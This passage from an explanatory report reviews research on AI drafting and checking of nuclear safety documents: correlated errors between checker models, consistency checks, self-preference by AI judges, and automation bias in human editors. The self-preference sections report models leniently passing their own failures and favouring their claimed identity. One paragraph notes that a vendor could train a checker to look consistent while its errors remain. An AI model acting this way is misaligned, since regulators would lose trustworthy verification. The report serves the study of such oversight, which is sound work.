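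Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could account for a good part of the 0.56 correlation. If the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. If half of those 8 per cent are errors in the key, they alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would make little difference. The 0.56 is probably too high as a measure of real shared error, though nobody knows by how much.

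The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. Suppose a small model that is wrong 34 per cent of the time checks the choices of a frontier model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time. By the formula, both would be wrong in about 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent when the checker is a second frontier model. But the small model would object to about a third of the frontier model's correct choices, so somebody would have to review many false alarms.

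### Agreement as an answer key

An agency might also use a good model to measure how accurate a drafting tool is. Kim and colleagues tested this using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had chosen the same one. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. An agency that audited a weaker drafting tool this way would underestimate how many errors it made.

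When two models were both wrong on these questions, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Their answers differed the other 40 per cent of the time, which is a reason to have a checker work out its own answer where the answer is a number or a choice from a list. Two models that both get a leakage rate wrong may arrive at different figures, and the mismatch would reveal an error. A checker that only says whether it accepts the drafter's figure doesn't produce a second figure to compare.

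Confidence scores may not reveal shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Where Jev was most confident but disagreed with human raters, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Much of the material was essays and chat replies graded on a scale, and the models mostly graded lower than people did. Some of these "errors" may therefore reflect a stricter reading of the scale, which is less worrying than a shared mistake of fact.

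In the study closest to permit review, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched companies' annual reports for debt-covenant thresholds, the financial limits that a borrower promises its lender to respect. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had found one, and they found a threshold in 16 of the 220 reports where all four had found none. Overall, all four systems missed the threshold in an estimated one in eight of the reports that contained one.

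These misses came from rules that all four systems shared, such as which passages the software selected and which kinds of clause the instructions mentioned, so swapping one model for another would not have fixed them. The Idaho tool's relevance cut-off, which dropped the wind and snow loads from a draft, is the same kind of rule. The readers were also language models, so the estimate leaves out any threshold they also missed.

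In related work on citations by the same research group, two experts judged whether passages from the source kept the meaning of 100 quotations by a language model. Two language models judging the same 100 agreed with each other on 86, but on 6 of those, both experts had chosen a different label from the models.

### Adding more checkers

If one AI checker leaves 22 errors, an agency might try ten checkers. The *effective number* of judges gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose each judge's error score has variance v and every pair has correlation ρ. The average over n judges then has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), while the average over m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

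Hossain and colleagues applied this formula to ten judges, using five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent ones. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here a little under 5. The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

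The effective number describes how much an average of verdicts would vary by chance. It doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten, and it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. In one test, the researchers altered the answer key so that wrong majorities came mainly from a group of judges that were sensitive to the order of the answers. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority became less reliable.

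It is mainly useful as a warning against counting votes as separate pieces of evidence. In up to 28 per cent of the researchers' comparisons, treating every vote as an independent observation produced a statistically significant winner, but treating each question as one observation did not. Likewise, ten passed AI checks on a permit file would not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. In Kohli's main analysis, item difficulty,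 measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall. Some items are ambiguous, so a few of the unanimous errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share.

An agency that knew every pairwise correlation between its checkers still could not work out how often three or more of them would all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate can differ between groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations. Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among their answers could get those right. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, compared with the roughly 2.3 per cent expected from the pairwise correlations, though with only 17 such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per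 cent.

Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on some of the same questions. This seems to happen more often when the answer options are removed. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in this open form, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7 per cent. A safety chapter has no answer options, so the open form is the closer comparison.

### Checking a claim against its opposite

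Measuring any of the error rates so far requires knowing the right answers, which an agency reviewing a new reactor doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by showing each model a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reviewer can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have made a shared error.

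Counting these cases gives a minimum for the false agreement rate, which the researchers call the *consistency floor*. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The check finds those 6, so an agency would know the false agreement rate was at least 6 per cent. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so that model doesn't contradict itself. If both models do this, the check can't distinguish their verdicts from agreement on the truth.

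The share of errors the check finds depends on the kind of mistake the models make. When the models had their usual tendency to say yes, the check found 71 to 98 per cent of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it found 30 to 78 per cent. For probes trained on both halves of each pair, it found as little as 5 per cent on one dataset. The check therefore works best on models that often contradict themselves. A vendor that trained its checker to be consistent could bring the check's minimum estimate of errors close to zero without removing the errors.

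The check also needs a proper opposite for every claim, which is easy to write for "the test ran at full pressure" but hard for "the margin is adequate". If a claim and its supposed opposite could both be true, as with two readings of a vague term, accepting both is not a mistake, and the floor is no longer a guaranteed minimum. The check also would not have found the missing wind and snow loads, because an omission contains no claim to reverse.

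To find errors that leave no contradiction, the researchers ranked the claims that both models accepted by the certainty of the less certain probe. In the least certain tenth, 23 per cent of claims were false, compared with about 10 per cent of all accepted claims. A reviewer with time for a few spot checks could use this ranking to choose which claims to check. The ranking requires access to the models' internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give.

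### Checking a draft instead of a fixed claim

Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims. Neither model judged text the other had written, and the researchers say errors may correlate more strongly when one does. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which is not how a reviewing agent would work. The measured correlations are therefore a rough guide to permit review, where the checker reads the drafter's text.

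The closest evidence on how models judge their own answers comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about scans and slides, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. If a model accepted half of the others' wrong answers, this would mean accepting 70 to 90 per cent of its own. Self-preference could contribute to this, but so could repeated error, since a model that misreads a scan once is likely to misread it again.

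A second test supports the latter explanation. Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79 per cent of cases, it made the same or a compatible error. If a drafting model that accepts 10 per cent of false claims repeated its mistakes at that rate, 79 of its 100 errors would survive a check by the same model. By the formula, the correlation would be 0.77, far above the averages for pairs of different models. This suggests that having the same model redo the work from scratch is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, although the test used small models working with images, and larger ones working with text may do better.

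Giving the model a narrower question helped. The researchers used the disagreement between the proposed answer and a rival one to define a specific thing to look for in the image. A fresh session that had seen neither answer recorded what was there, and that observation settled the disagreement. This lowered the share of wrong answers the models accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. A reviewing agent could do something similar by looking up one named value in a test report before it sees the drafter's figure.

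### When a correlated check is worth having

A checker that shares some of the drafter's mistakes is still useful. In the worked example, the drafter makes 100 errors, all of which would go into the file without a check. The checker catches 95 of them if the two systems' errors are independent, 78 at a correlation of 0.26, and about 71 at 0.36. Even at the highest possible correlation, it catches 50, because it is more accurate than the drafter.

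The false claims that the checker catches make up a share p₁ − FA of all claims, where p₁ is the drafter's error rate and FA is the share of claims that are false but accepted. When drafter and checker have the same error rate p, this share equals p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It falls linearly as the correlation rises and reaches zero only when the two make the same mistakes. If both error rates are 10 per cent, the checker catches 58 of every 100 errors at a correlation of 0.36 and 21 at 0.77.

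The check is worth having if the errors it catches are serious enough to justify the expense of running it and the time spent on false alarms. Running it is inexpensive, so the false alarms matter most, and the formula leaves them out. Suppose a chapter contains 2,000 true statements and 10 false ones. At a correlation of 0.26, the checker finds about 8 of the false ones. If it also flags 5 per cent of the true ones, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to review each, those false alarms take 25 hours. That time is well spent if one of the 8 errors is a wrong safety limit, but not if they are all misspelt names.

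Experiments with planted errors also show that a second review finds more errors, even when the same model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 150 planted errors as the earlier study of fresh sessions. One fresh-session review by the drafting model had found about 27 per cent of the errors, and two such reviews together found 42.7 per cent. Pairing one review by the drafting model with one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, raised this to 56.7 per cent. However, that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the drafting model.

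*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also found only partial overlap between reviewers running on different models. Of the paragraphs flagged by at least one of three AI reviewers, 32 per cent were flagged by all three. Some of the other flags were presumably false alarms.

How much a check helps also depends on the type of question. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. It helped much less with questions of factual knowledge, because confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A model that recalculates a radiation dose from the source data has a fair chance of catching a mistake in the draft, even if the same model wrote it. But a second reading won't reveal whether the NRC has withdrawn a piece of guidance if the model lacks that information.

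## Do AI models go easy on text they wrote themselves?

A model may miss errors in its own draft because it lacks the knowledge to spot them or because it is biased in favour of its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the second explanation prominent in 2024 with an experiment on news summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the experiment showed that leading models recognise and favour their own summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more, and further training strengthened both tendencies. If a model favoured its own safety chapter in this way, an agency could fix the problem by having a different model review the chapter.

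Using a different model for review works only if authorship causes the preference. A model may also prefer its own text because the text is better, in which case there is no bias to remove. It may prefer a familiar style, which a different model trained on similar text could also prefer. Or it may be responding to a prompt that says or implies the text is its own, in which case the agency can remove that cue and keep the same model.

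### How researchers tell these causes apart

In the usual test, a model sees its own answer next to another model's and picks the better one. Many models favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, so researchers show each pair twice with the order swapped. They then average the two results or discard pairs where the model changes its choice.

A model that writes well should win many of these comparisons, so researchers also need an independent judgment of which text is better. In mathematics or programming, they can check the answer. For summaries and advice, they often use *gold judges*, usually several strong models from other developers that vote. When a model picks its own text, Barzdukas and colleagues call it *legitimate self-preference* if the gold judges agree and *illegitimate self-preference* if they prefer the other text.

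Suppose a model compares its own text with another text in 100 pairs, and its own is better in 60 of them. It picks its own text in 54 of those 60 pairs and in 16 of the other 40. The illegitimate rate is 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. The net bias is only 10 percentage points (70 picks minus 60), because the 6 times the model wrongly rejected its own text offset 6 of the 16 times it wrongly picked it. For permit review the illegitimate rate matters more, because it covers the cases where something is wrong with the model's text.

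To measure the effect of a label, researchers keep the text the same and change only what the prompt says about its author.

### Weak judges and shared taste

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured net bias on chat questions, using three models as gold judges. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 per cent of the time, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen had underrated itself. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50 per cent of the time. The gold judges are only a rough standard, since people agreed with them on 74 of 100 pairs.

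Small models seemed far more biased than large ones, but a later check on the same data suggests that the smallest Qwen model was mostly guessing. That model, with half a billion parameters, had a net bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced it with an equally inferior answer from another model and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, its choice didn't depend on who wrote the answer. The smallest Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 49.8 per cent chance of winning, and gave other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers are nearly always worse, it will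 appear very biased.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original news-summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, though this result is based on only 163 cases.

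The remaining bias was mostly in larger models. On the chat questions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points. Llama-3.3-70B did so by 23 points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The results were similar when the researchers compared only answers with the same mistake, which suggests that the models weren't favouring their own wrong answers simply because they still judged them correct. An agency will want a capable checker, so it can't assume that better models will remove the bias. But if a checker is guessing, the agency needs a better one, and a different model of the same quality won't help.

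Models also share some preferences. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether five models, which had both written and judged the descriptions, each favoured their own. After subtracting how attractive each writer's text was to all the judges and how much each judge liked AI text in general, the analysis found a premium of 1.9 percentage points for a model's own text (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. All five models date from before 2025. Żatuchin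 discloses running a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses the original team's public data.

Switching to a different reviewing model doesn't remove a preference for AI-written text that all models share. That preference could also be unfair to some applicants, if an AI reviewer were more lenient with a chapter written by AI than with an equally sound one written by an engineer. Nobody has tested this with permits, and choosing between two product descriptions is very different from checking a safety case.

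Some of this preference probably comes from style. Żatuchin cites work showing that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one style, which cut the net bias of a small Llama model from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Models from the same family as the drafting model may share its preferences more closely. Żatuchin's survey lists studies in which judges favoured other models of their own family by 3 to 12 points. If an agency changes the checker, it should therefore choose one from another family.

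### What the prompt says about the author

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), a single line in the prompt could reverse a model's preferences. On its public website, GPT-4o matched good words with "GPT" and bad words with a rival's name in 90 to 98 per cent of cases. The preference vanished when the researchers used the interface for programmers, where the model apparently had no information about its identity. It returned when they told the model that it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it almost always matched the good words with that name instead.

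The effect also appeared in practical advice. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told in the prompt that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.8 and a Gemini-powered one 4.6. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.6 and 5.1. These experiments tested names and products, not review of a model's own writing, but they suggest that a checker's hidden instructions could influence its verdict if the draft names the model that wrote it.

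Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, came closer to separating the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose, so judges could not recognize an author by style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections, differences in strictness between judges, and two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With labels, a selection scored about 4.9 when the prompt called it the judge's own and 4.5 when it credited another language model, almost regardless of which model had actually made it.

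Telling a model to be fair seems to do little. When Lehr and colleagues instructed a model to be "neutral and unbiased", the share of cases favouring its assigned identity fell only from 65.6 to 64.9 per cent. Barzdukas and colleagues warned a Llama model about self-preference before it compared summaries, but this corrected none of its illegitimate choices. Removing the author's name is a better precaution. Changing the model but leaving the name in could introduce the opposite bias, since the judges in Chae and colleagues' study gave work lower marks when told another model had produced it.

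### Finding errors in a draft

These studies measure which text a model prefers, but an agency needs to know whether the model finds mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* found that moving an error from the user's message to the model's own reply cut the correction rate by an average of 64.5 per cent across 14 models. At that average, a model that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in a user's message would correct about 28 if they appeared in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors they had missed.

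However, the researcher had planted those errors, and the model would not have made many of them itself. When models were shown their own natural errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A new session may help a model catch some of its own errors, but it will still miss most of them.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a clearer benefit from a new session. They had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how likely each fix was to be correct, then ran tests to see which worked. In a new session, a working fix received a higher rating than a broken one in about 99 out of 100 random pairings. This fell to 92 when the model gave its rating in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Ratings given in the same conversation rose most for broken fixes.

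In a new session, stating who had written the code changed the average rating by at most about half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues found a shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the coding test, where the text appeared mattered much more than the stated author. The leniency largely vanished when a model rated another model's code in the same format. A vendor that tested its checker only on other people's drafts could therefore miss the problem.

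Song's experiments with planted errors found no such benefit. The first version of the fresh-session study reported an advantage over a single review in the original session, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that most of the recorded comments from one run appeared word for word in the script that created the results file. Without that run, the difference was not significant.

This result may differ from that of Khullar and colleagues because the errors were of a different kind. Song inserted the errors after drafting, so the reviewing model had not made them itself. In the coding study, the model was most lenient on work it had just produced. An agency should open a new session for the check, because it would lose little by doing so, even though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

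In Song's later experiment, reviews by a different model scored higher than the drafting model's own on technical tutorials, but lower on code. Scores were out of 100 and combined the share of planted errors found with the share of comments that were correct. On the tutorials, the drafting model reviewing in a new session scored 24.5, while other models scored between 30.1 and 42.1. On code, it scored 40.7, higher than any other model. A safety chapter is more like the tutorials than the code, so this is some support for using a different model as the reviewer.

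The scoring may have exaggerated the gap. The scoring program looked for words that matched a Korean answer key, but in one run 20 of the drafting model's 30 fresh reviews were in English. The other models also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, mostly by saying real features or tools did not exist. A checker whose training data ended before the NRC revised its guidance might object to a correct citation in the same way.

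A model can also be too hard on its own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Different reviewers then accepted or rejected the same answers, and Gemini had one chance to revise each rejected answer.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
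|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini caught more errors in its own answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected 18 right answers. It then kept 15 of those unchanged and changed the other three to wrong answers. If a person had to resolve every rejection, self-review would find more errors but raise many false alarms. If the drafting model revised its work automatically, gpt-oss-20b would be the safer reviewer, though the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant. About a sixth of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so it may detect errors better than the table shows.

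### Scoring against written criteria

A permit reviewer normally checks one document against guidance instead of choosing between two drafts. The closest experiments use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a text either meets or fails. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. They compared how often a model wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of models from other families.

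On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges were more lenient toward their own failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5 was right on 97 per cent of all the criteria, so its ratio compares two small error rates. Some of the leniency may also come from judges repeating their original mistakes, as with the medical images. On the simpler writing instructions, the bias was statistically clear for only two judges.

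Rubrics produced much less self-preference than pairwise choices. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to including good judges, and a smaller part to the variety of families. This is another reason for an agency to test how well a new checker works before choosing it for being different from the AI that wrote the draft.

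The researchers also studied medical chat answers, using human-written criteria that often required judgment. Self-preference could shift a model's overall score by as much as 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of models, while some judges, including two Llama models, were harder on their own answers. Criteria describing a fault were more prone to self-preference than criteria describing something desirable. An agency could try both wordings, asking whether a chapter "gives a source for every limit" and whether it "contains limits without a source", and look into any contradictory answers.

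### How far the results apply to a 200-page safety analysis

None of these experiments used a document nearly as long as Gordian's 208-page chapter. Song's test documents were typically no longer than about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly eight pages. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, and a fresh session doesn't help if the chapter alone fills the session. An agency could have the model check one section at a time, but the model might then miss a pressure limit in one section that contradicts a limit in another.

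The bias toward a familiar style is probably weaker in a safety analysis than in chat answers. Safety analyses follow a set format and take much of their wording from earlier reports, and engineers often edit them several times. By the final check, it may be hard to tell which sentences the model wrote.

The effect of reviewing in the original conversation could apply more directly to drafting tools whose AI agents write and review in one continuous exchange, such as the one in the Idaho study. It is unknown whether that tool's reviewing agents treated the draft as their own work. A developer could test this by giving the reviewing agent the same drafts, with the drafter's real mistakes left in, both within that exchange and in a new session.

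Self-preference also depends on the type of question. In the medical study, criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to it than criteria about accuracy. Reviewing a safety chapter likewise requires both factual checks and judgment. A program could compare the leakage limit in the chapter with the one in the design document. Deciding whether the chapter adequately justifies the margin below that limit takes judgment, so a lenient checker would be harder to detect there.

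## Do people still catch errors when the text arrives already drafted?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. An engineer makes a commission error by signing a chapter with the wrong leakage limit after seeing the right one in the Idaho design document, and an omission error by never thinking about snow loads because the chapter doesn't mention them.

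Omissions are the bigger worry in a long document. A reader can check a wrong figure by following its citation, but a missing topic has no citation. To notice it, the reader needs their own list of what the chapter should cover or has to go back to the source files, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a related problem with an AI tool for clinicians. When the tool withheld its uncertain predictions, automation bias did less harm overall, but false negatives increased, possibly because people took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

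The term automation bias comes from Mosier and Skitka, whose work grew out of research on aviation. Anchoring is an older idea that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974 as a general feature of human judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites a strict measure of automation bias. People first answer alone, then see the system's output, and the researchers count how often a right answer changes to a wrong one. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. An agency can't easily apply this measure to its own staff, because an engineer who starts from a finished draft never records a first answer.

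### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

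Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants did so, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

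Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline without AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone, so at least part of the harm is real.

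People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to follow incorrect advice. In permit review, an engineer might similarly dismiss a correct warning from an AI checker. The experiment measured only commission errors, so it doesn't show what people miss when the AI gives no advice.

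### Which errors readers find

Some errors are much easier to find than others, even when the evidence is on the same screen. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the workers had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

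| Error in the AI's figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

The workers had the rules for what counts at the bottom of every screen, and most still missed the last kind of error. Gordian's confusion between safety limits and operating ranges is probably closest to this kind, since the number is real and the reader has to understand what it stands for to notice the mistake. The workers weren't emissions specialists, and an engineer should do better in their own field, but the errors that proofreading removes will probably be the ones that matter least.

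Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a correction took. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. The same pattern could still be a problem in a safety chapter, because accepting a wrong limit can do far more harm than querying a right one.

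The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that when people correct a machine's labels, the errors that remain tend to follow a pattern, whereas people who label from scratch make more random errors. Two engineers who review the same draft may therefore share errors, much as two AI models do.

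### People who edit AI drafts at work

People who edit drafts at work usually have more time and know the subject better than people doing an online task. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible network break-ins. They built an AI assistant that looked up the evidence for an alert and drafted the report. Six experienced analysts, most or all of them students, used it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026.

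The analysts tended to either keep a draft nearly whole or write their own report. In 59 of the 108 cases, the final report was at least 95 per cent similar to the draft. The analysts used some or all of the draft's text in 91 per cent of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent and kept its recommended action in 69 per cent. An agency that measured independence by counting edits would miss most of these disagreements, because analysts often changed only the last few sentences.

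Analysts' changes mostly went in one direction. They deleted the recommended action in 34 cases and never added one that the assistant had not proposed. In 26 cases they deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain, often with good reason. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant called uncertain and analysts closed as harmless involved the same kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at a university commonly set up these tunnels on their own devices, but the assistant did not have this information.

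Nobody reinvestigated the alerts, so it is unknown whether the analysts dismissed a real attack. They may have added no actions because the assistant had already proposed everything necessary, or because they did not look beyond its list. Either way, someone who later opens the file will see a confident conclusion and none of the doubt that was in the draft.

The analysts were suspicious of the assistant at first. In its first four weeks they used it on only three alerts, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. After the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, the analysts used it on 105 alerts in two months. The screenshots let them confirm a result without repeating the search. However, a screenshot can't show that the assistant failed to run a search it should have run, so screenshots help more with errors of commission than with errors of omission.

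*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI drafting with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. Eight officials wrote questions for past claims, alternating between weeks with AI drafts and weeks without. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones were written with AI drafts.

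The AI drafts saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. In complex cases, the officials spent the time saved on editing. All eight still rated the tool as useful. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and they wrote markedly better questionnaires with it. Reviewers had strongly preferred their colleagues' work to theirs without AI, but that gap disappeared with AI. Two people are a very small group, but their results are the clearest sign here that a draft can reduce omissions as well as cause them.

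People can also keep most of an AI draft and still review it seriously. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists kept 93.9 per cent of an AI-written draft report. But they wrote more than half of the final text themselves, and their two most consequential corrections contradicted the AI's text. They had set out to produce a full assessment, so they had to look for what was missing.

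Two other studies of professionals at work found little sign of automation bias. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. Their clinical notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had no report. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the report wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake, because the researchers didn't plant any.

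*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined real mistakes, although the tool was a risk score, not a language model. The score helped call workers decide which reports about children's welfare to investigate, and it was sometimes wrong. The workers still sent about 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation, and scores that were too low seemed to have no effect on how they handled high-risk cases. They could do this because they had other information about each case.

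### When the draft changes the writer's mind

A draft can also influence what its editor believes. Researchers led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman at Cornell Tech had people write about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences in ways that favoured one side. Afterwards, the attitudes of those who used the tool had moved toward the side it favoured. The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

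Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who had not accepted the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most people did not notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments. An engineer's view of a pressure limit should be harder to change than a view on standardised testing, because the engineer can consult test data. But whether a margin is "adequate" is more like an opinion, and a draft that calls it adequate could influence the engineer in a similar way.

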